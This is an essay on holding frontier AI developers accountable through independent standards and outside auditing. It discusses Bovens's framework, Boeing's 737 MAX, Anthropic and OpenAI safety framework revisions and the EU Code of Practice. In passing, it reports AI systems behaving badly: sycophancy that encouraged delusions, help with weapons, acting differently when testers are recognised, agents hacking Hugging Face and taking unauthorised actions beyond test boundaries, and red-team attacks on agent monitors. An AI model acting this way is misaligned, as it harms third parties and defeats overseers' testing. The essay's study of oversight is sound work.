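# Accountability in AI companies: independent standards and independent oversight

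## What accountability means, and who owes it to whom

Accountability in AI companies concerns who can make AI developers explain how they handle danger, who can judge the explanation, and what happens if it falls short. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies whose models work at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Much of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from the companies themselves. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that names the risks the company measures and the steps it will take when a model reaches some threshold. Some also publish risk reports, which present evidence and arguments about how dangerous their models are at a given time. Outsiders check some of this work, but less strictly than they check consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,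 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) records the commitment and adds that at most laboratories outsiders can still only ask, warn or publish, and cannot stop anything. Whether such an arrangement amounts to accountability depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely.

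### An actor, a forum and consequences

Most of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from outside AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone, and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

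A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The duty can come from law or custom, or an actor can take it on voluntarily, as organisations do when they commission an audit nobody required. An organisation without such a duty, free to offer whatever account it likes to nobody in particular, falls outside the definition.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens wants the definition to include the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, because without it he sees no difference between being held to account and handing over information when it suits. He then widens "sanctions" to "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Consequences include a fine, a minister's resignation, a veto over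 the actor's decision, and a career ruined by bad publicity.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to several arrangements for governing AI and gives the top rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. The paper rates the use of COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, two grades lower. The vendor withholds information about the tool as a trade secret, and when the tool errs, neither the vendor nor the jurisdiction has to justify itself in any structured setting. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but COMPAS is simple enough for any competent statistician to audit,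 so the problem lies in the institutions and a more intelligible model would not fix it.

Bovens's definition fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because it treats accountability as retrospective, with the actor explaining its conduct after the fact. He separates accountability from control, which also covers orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone to be able to stop a decision before its effects become irreversible. This matters for a technology that might do irreversible harm, since a later inquiry can't undo it, however good it is. Bovens's position is closer to theirs than it looks, because he accepts that actors change course when they expect a bad judgement, and he counts a veto among the consequences. A decision to release a model is also conduct, so a forum can judge it before the release if the company has to bring it the decision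 in time.

### Who answers, and to whom

Bovens's relation is descriptive. An observer can use it to tell whether an actor answers to a forum, but not which actors ought to answer to which forums. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) tries to fill that gap for machine learning. It takes four questions from Bovens (who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances) and combines them with an older idea from moral philosophy, that people should answer for harm they cause through faulty action. It concludes that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that suffering the harm is almost always enough to give someone a place in the forum.

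An institution can be accountable to one group but not to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of the World Bank, which is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics talk past each other because they have different groups in mind when they say "accountable". An AI company could be in the same position if it gives its board and shareholders a full account every quarter but gives none to the public, which bears the risk.

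Several forums could demand an account from an AI company:

- The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which makes it powerful, but it sits inside the company. Few boards have a documented body for the job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver got above 25 per cent.
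- Assessors, meaning any person or body outside the developer that examines its models or practices, bring expertise and usually have no power to enforce.
- Regulators can demand information and punish, within their borders and within whatever the law covers.
- Courts apply the most detailed standards, and Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind for that reason. They have to wait for someone to bring a case.
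- Investors can withhold money. Rosenbacke and colleagues think they more often put a price on speed than on risk.
- The public, including journalists and campaign groups, can demand an account without holding any office. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats such protest as an attempt to claim the standing of a forum, which companies may meet by complying, bargaining, deflecting or refusing outright.

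Each forum wants different information and judges by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A company can satisfy one forum with conduct that another would condemn.

Bovens also describes the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that a forum cannot tell whom to question. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, which is quick, or it can call the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the rest, or judge each individual by what they did. Bovens considers the last option the fairest way to assign blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to attach a named person to every consequential decision, including early ones that make a release almost inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. They want to prevent committees from obscuring who is responsible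 for a decision, without making one employee bear the blame for a whole institution's failure.

Three assessors come up repeatedly. METR is a non-profit research organisation in California that measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour, particularly signs that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, but it is not a regulator.

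Assessors' work goes by several names. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A review critically examines the developer's own risk assessment and the evidence behind it. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An investigation is an outside inquiry into a particular incident. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as models.

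### Responsibility, transparency, liability and safety

Accountability often travels with four other things, and each of them can turn up without it.

Responsibility ties a person to an outcome. An engineer who waves through a worrying test result is responsible for doing so even if nobody ever asks about it, but in that case the engineer has not been held accountable. People can also be accountable without being responsible, though philosophers disagree about this. Lechterman notes that many think a person must be responsible for something before being accountable for it, while Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, argued in 1996 that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Her view is more useful for companies that deploy AI systems nobody fully controls, because it means a company can owe an explanation before anyone has settled whose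 fault it was.

Transparency lets others see information, but accountability also requires someone to question the company about it. Lechterman recalls that Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm works, and that prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. No particular body had the job of questioning Reddit about the code. Bovens regards openness as only a prerequisite of accountability, because it gives a forum material to work with but does not create the forum. Accountability also doesn't require everything to be public. Some details of a dangerous model should stay confidential, and a company can account for those to an auditor in private.

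Legal liability is exposure to a claim or a penalty. A company can settle a lawsuit on confidential terms, without admitting anything, and so pay for a harm without explaining to anyone how it happened. When a trial compels testimony, however, the court acts as a forum that can demand an explanation.

Safety is the hardest of the four to distinguish from accountability, because it is the reason everyone wants accountability. If a company shelves a model because its own tests alarmed its staff, people are safer, but the company has answered to nobody. Much of the safety at the frontier may be of this kind, since Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable existing systems. A company might also answer fully to a strict forum that applies a weak standard, which would make its models no less dangerous.

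### Three hard cases

If a company publishes two hundred careful pages on the safety of its new model but nobody may question it about them, it has been transparent without being accountable. It has informed people and perhaps justified itself. The public could serve as the forum, since experts can criticise the document and damage the company's reputation, and Bovens does count bad publicity as a consequence. But he doubts that public reporting is a full accountability mechanism where the possibility of judgement and sanction is missing. Critics who can read only what the company chose to write will also struggle to find the holes. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *LAAF* (2026), a review of work on accountability for language models, calls this failure of accountability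 "disclosure without consequence" and warns that documentation is the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

Read literally, Bovens's definition counts a company as accountable for obeying a safety rule it can rewrite at will, provided some forum can question the company and penalize a breach. His list of elements doesn't cover who wrote the standard. *LAAF* adds standards as a separate element, and Lechterman goes further, holding that the main job of accountability is to verify compliance with principles once people have settled what the principles are. A company that can rewrite its rule can amend it when it becomes inconvenient, and the forum will then find no breach. A rule the company wrote itself can still have value. The problem is that the company can change it without answering for the change. If it had to give notice of any change and defend it before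 a forum that could object, it would have to account for the rewriting too.

In the last case, an assessor finds and reports a serious fault but has no one to make the company fix it. This is closer to accountability than it may seem. As Bovens observes, national audit offices are mostly in the same position. They expose waste and recommend improvements, then leave it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. The assessor doesn't need the power to punish, as long as someone who has that power can see the report. Where the process ends with the report, Rosenbacke and colleagues would say that the company is answerable but not accountable. Developers sometimes act anyway. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in testing before release and that developers then addressed. This is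 good evidence that outside testing improves safety, but weaker evidence of accountability, because it doesn't show what would have happened to a developer that declined to address them.

These cases suggest a stricter definition than Bovens's. An AI company is accountable for safety when people it does not control judge it by standards it does not control, and when an adverse judgement has consequences. The people must be independent as well as the standards, because a company that can replace an assessor whose findings it dislikes is as free as one that can rewrite the standards.

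### Five questions to put to any arrangement

The definition is too abstract to apply directly to a contract between a developer and an assessor, or to a clause in a safety framework. Five plainer questions cover most of what the definition covers.

1. Who sets the standard? Where many standards compete, Lechterman warns, companies can pick the ones that burden them least, so it matters who chooses the standard as well as who drafts it.
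2. Who sees the evidence? An assessor confined to the public version of a model cannot say much about systems that the company uses only internally, or about how it reached its decisions.
3. Who chooses and pays the assessor? The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes its members as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. The developer makes that choice.
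4. Who decides what to publish? According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.
5. What follows from a bad finding? *LAAF* notes that a governance committee can exist and meet without any recorded instance of its altering a deployment decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a figure that would expose this: how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

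## The argument for outside scrutiny, and the objections to it

Outside scrutiny takes up a developer's time and requires the developer to share confidential information with outsiders, so supporters need to explain why it is worth having. Their argument has five premises.

1. People who cannot check a developer's safety claims bear the risk if those claims are false.
2. Commercial pressure and shared blind spots bias a developer's judgement of itself.
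3. Publication does not cure this, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read.
4. Outsiders with access can find what insiders miss or withhold.
5. Their findings change what the developer does.

The argument depends on all five claims, since scrutiny that found nothing new, or that developers ignored, would be a burden with no benefit. The claims about who bears the risk and about the limits of publication have the best evidence. Evidence of bias comes mostly from other industries, and evidence that outsiders find new things is recent and comes largely from the outsiders themselves. The claim that developers act on the findings is mostly an assumption, though there are some encouraging examples.

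### Who bears the risk, and why publication falls short

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a METR post that beSpacific (2026) reprinted. Hugging Face could not check OpenAI's precautions beforehand. Brundage and colleagues say users, insurers, investors and policymakers are in the same position. This evidence does not establish how large the risk is, and people who think it is small will want to pay for less scrutiny.

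Confidentiality is easier to overcome than the need for expertise, since a developer could often publish more than it does. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but a lay reader of a company's test results would not know to ask whether the model had recognised the testers.

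### What Boeing's employees did not pass on

There is little direct evidence that AI developers overrate their own safety. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* criticizes companies for testing models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claiming broad abilities like reasoning, but that might be ordinary salesmanship. Brundage and colleagues rely instead on the record of other industries in which companies have been "checking their own homework".

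The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test because Boeing's employees did part of the regulator's work. The aircraft's new engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and another from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

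The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked whether systems and designs met the FAA's requirements. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly and about its response to bad sensor data. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. He did not tell the FAA about his concerns, and Boeing did not adequately change the design in response. In 2013 a representative had also agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim function, which would help Boeing avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training.

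Boeing also kept the result of a simulator test to itself. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA or its customers. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House inquiry, later wrote that Boeing had concealed a broken warning alert from the FAA for more than a year. The alert, which should have told pilots that the aircraft's sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

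The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a finding that is awkward for anyone designing oversight, because Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process and the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The inspector general found, too, that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not independent enough under the arrangement. Boeing settled two cases for $1.21 million over allegations that it had put undue pressure on such employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

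This case is good evidence about commercial pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the House staff found several instances in which Boeing's efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule endangered passengers. The case offers less support for shared blind spots. One employee saw the danger and another measured it, but the information never reached anyone outside the company who could act on it.

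David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026, thinks the market already disciplines AI companies. In posts quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he argued that they face massive liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish models that behave unpredictably. Those incentives are real, but Boeing had them too, and it faced the consequences of its mistakes after people had died. The MAX had been out of service for 18 months when the House staff reported.

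The case also shows how outside oversight can fail. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. The House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions at Boeing's urging. But one disaster doesn't show how often delegation goes wrong, and the inspector general credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record.

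### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models to allow the tests, and both published their results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and Claude scored the results. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help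 with making bombs and drugs and with planning attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple request.

All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model eventually encouraged a simulated user's apparent delusions. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did this especially often.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in the tests for it, while Opus 4 did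 worse with reasoning on than off.

Little of this seems to have surprised the developers, and the public probably learned more from it than either company did. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, and that its own tests had already shown the strength of its reasoning models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models, but did not say which were new to it.

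The exercise was also a weak test of what access can do. Each company tested models the other was already selling, through a public interface, and Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic's tools suited Claude better than OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using them in about 6 per cent of conversations. The testers were rivals in the same industry, so they may share some of its blind spots, although Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had often matched or beaten its own.

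More recent work fits the premise better. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes a report of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported a similar result from a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. "Novel" is METR's own word, but if it means new to the developer, these discoveries are what we would expect if the argument is right.

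### Whether the findings change anything

Both companies reported improvements after testing each other's models. Anthropic found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported gains on both with GPT-5. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before either company had published its findings, and neither company attributes its improvements to the other's findings. METR's review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models is more promising evidence, because METR published its recommendations together with what OpenAI did about them.

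In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists changes the company made after this incident and another, and announces a plan for METR to carry out an independent review. The institute's report may well have contributed to those changes, but it is hard to say how much.

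Developers can also ignore the bodies that test their models before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that developers have no obligation to listen to them. Boeing's representative was right about MCAS in 2016, but the design still didn't change enough.

### The expertise is inside the companies

The people who built a model usually understand it best. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't cover. Few outside organisations could assemble such a team.

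In a 2024 online discussion, a commenter defending Anthropic's safety policy said they knew of no third party that could perform an audit and called the idea "a fabricated option". Someone from METR replied that its capacity was limited, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The commenter had a point at the time, because METR had described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and had asked people not to regard it as audits.

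Outsiders can now do much that the commenter doubted they could. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning in October 2025, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Two of its staff and a contractor also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit by AVERI, which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits. However, Krywko found in September 2026 that the field still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

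The best reply to this objection is that outsiders can question the experts without replacing them. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But auditors then risk depending on what those people choose to mention, as the FAA did with Boeing, so they need enough expertise of their own to recognize an incomplete answer.

### Access creates security risks

Each assessor with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another place to attack. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, a researcher put an application online in March with a login check that could fail without anyone noticing. An attacker got in, stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its ordinary work also uses a great deal of computing.

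In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials, possibly to get access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never exploited it and that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information.

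Tests can also escape an assessor's control. OpenAI (2026) said in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity evaluations at two external testing partners. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the outside tester Irregular describes cases that affected the real world and the measures it took in response.

The objection is right that keeping outsiders away would remove some of the routes to the models, but it would not make them secure, because developers have similar problems, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. The remedy is to limit what each assessor holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's internal barriers helped limit what the attacker could reach in March, because the researcher whose application the attacker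 entered had no access to sensitive models or data. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. An assessor that can't meet this kind of standard should work with less sensitive material.

### A favourable report gives false comfort

A clean report can persuade people that a model is safe when the assessor has only failed to find a problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators get the burden of proof backwards, because they let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. A commenter replied that evaluators' work had often helped to get regulations passed and taken seriously. That may be true, but readers can still mistake a limited test for a guarantee.

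A more direct answer is to make audit reports harder to misread. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much confidence its conclusions warrant and what assumptions they depend on. They also want the conclusions to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. Such warnings help only if people read them, and a company advertising a favourable result has little reason to emphasise them. Without an outside report, though, the public would have only the company's own assurance, which would be just as comforting but have less evidence behind it. A regulator could place the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to demonstrate safety before release, but it would still need someone independent to examine the demonstration.

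### Scrutiny slows useful work

Sacks calls one proposed oversight body "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their long queues. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article that admires him, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks also played a key role, along with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in lobbying Trump not to sign an order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models.

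His complaint applies to schemes in which a developer must wait for permission, but much outside scrutiny doesn't require that. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, and its three-week attacks on monitoring systems did not depend on holding back a product. However, a review after release can't prevent a bad release. To prevent harm, scrutiny must be able to delay a release, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm might be. Boeing's aircraft went into service two months after the FAA certified it, and by 2019 a longer examination would have seemed worth the delay.

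Expensive rules could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. The Illinois law deals with this by applying only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The assessors share an ideology

Sacks has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. She does not say what prompted the remark, but she reports that Trump officials distrusted the groups best placed to do this work because many have ties to effective altruism. Supporters of this movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, generally favour slowing AI development. Sacks has also claimed that public distrust of AI is manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who says a small circle of donors from the movement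 provides much of the money behind hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium.

The word "pseudoscience" overstates a real weakness. Assessors have no agreed standard, and Bowman and colleagues admit that they don't know how much their tests miss or how often the tests exaggerate. But developers use much the same methods to assess themselves. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that companies are responsible for making their products safe. If the available tests are worthless, neither the companies nor Sacks can know whether those products are safe.

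The concern about ideology is stronger. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may choose tests designed to find one and read ambiguous results as confirmation. Knowing who funds an assessor doesn't reveal whether a particular result is wrong. Other people, ideally including some who don't share the assessor's views, can check the result by repeating the test if the assessor publishes the method and the developer allows access. Interest in auditing already extends beyond one movement. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper include people from the Foundation for American Innovation and the Abundance Institute, think tanks that are generally enthusiastic about new technology, though contributing does not imply agreement with all of it. In September 2026 Trump himself endorsed outside auditors in a voluntary accord with AI companies, after a lunch that Sacks attended. Officials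 who still distrust the existing assessors could recruit sceptics to repeat those assessors' tests.

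## Standards a company does not set for itself

Assessors need a standard to judge a company against. AI auditing has no agreed one, as Krywko found, so an assessor can easily end up using the developer's own safety framework. Three questions help to tell how independent a standard is:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Who can change it?
3. Is it specific enough for a company to fail it?

Standards need to be specific, because even outsiders can write one so vague that every company meets it. A company that only has to "manage risk responsibly" is unlikely to fail an audit. A company can fail a standard only if some possible evidence would convince a disinterested person that the company broke it.

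A company can also write a precise rule, break it and then change it. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a three-month interval for testing models, and in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) reports the lapse on the policy's web page and says the next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is sensible and the delay probably harmed nobody, but the company had the power to change a deadline it had missed.

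### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

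Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

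The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

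Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that probably worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but an auditor can't find a company in breach of a promise to consider something.

Critics answered that a pledge that depends on other companies is drastically different from one that does not, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had always intended it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of complaints about the company that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of choices the company had made, including supporting a Californian safety law and delaying its Mythos model. Anthropic did give something up by making these choices,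 but it made them case by case, and nobody could have held it to them beforehand.

A later decision shows how competition affects a standard that a company sets alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, though it may extend this. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. So Anthropic restrains itself without a binding rule, but its waiting period is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for all developers.

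I think the company's reasoning is a good argument against relying on any company's own standard, and Anthropic comes close to saying so. It writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. The old pledge was weaker than its critics sometimes imply, because Anthropic judged for itself what counted as an acceptable risk. But employees and outsiders could quote it when they thought the company should stop.

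Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose any change to the policy. The board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. Anthropic has to publish the new text and a record of what changed by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice or answer their objections. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August begins by listing changes since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

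Companies sometimes loosen their own rules shortly before the rules would apply. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 standard, a set of security measures for its more dangerous models, to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The reasoning may be right, but it would have been more convincing from an organization that was not about to release a model.

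### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI faced the same competitive problem earlier and dealt with it differently. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision of the company's safety framework that promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. The revision also let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, was among its critics.

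According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI insisted that it would make any such change cautiously. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the change, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions make the clause better than its reputation. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment, and could at least ask for the analysis behind it. The main weakness is that OpenAI may lower its own standard when a rival behaves badly, which gives the least careful company at the frontier some influence over everyone else's rules. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and it would have an interest in finding that they weren't.

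OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a second document for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for practices that go beyond the law. Under the new document, OpenAI assesses models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. Some state laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, so a promise may be enforceable in one document but not in the other. An auditor should ask which document a company wants to be judged by.

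### The European Union's Code of Practice

The most developed standard that AI companies did not write is probably the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and around a thousand participants commented on it. AI companies took part and had their own workshops, so they influenced the text without controlling it.

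Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, which in practice are the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Signatories can't amend the text because the Commission's AI Office oversees its revision, and companies that violate the Act can be fined. The Code therefore does much better than any company's framework on who writes the standard and who controls it.

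It also requires signatories, in addition to running their own tests, to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. It also does not need them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after advertising an open call for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

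Both exceptions have a purpose. Repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste the time of the few people who can do the work, and a rule that nobody can comply with is useless. But the company is the first to judge whether a model is similar enough and whether a candidate is qualified. A regulator could check the search for candidates quite easily by reading the advertisement and the rejected applications. The claim that one model is as safe as another is much harder to check, particularly when the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

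The Code is weakest on the most important question, which is how much risk is too much. Signatories have to define measurable tiers of risk, explain when they would consider a risk acceptable, and hold back if it isn't. Outsiders wrote most of the standard, but each company sets its own tiers and its own level of acceptable risk, then justifies them to the AI Office.

### Standards for processes and standards for outcomes

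A process standard specifies how a company should manage a danger, for example by naming someone responsible and recording each decision. An outcome standard limits the danger. For biological weapons, a process standard might require a company to choose a limit on how much its model helps an amateur, test the model against that limit and document who approved the result, while an outcome standard would specify the limit.

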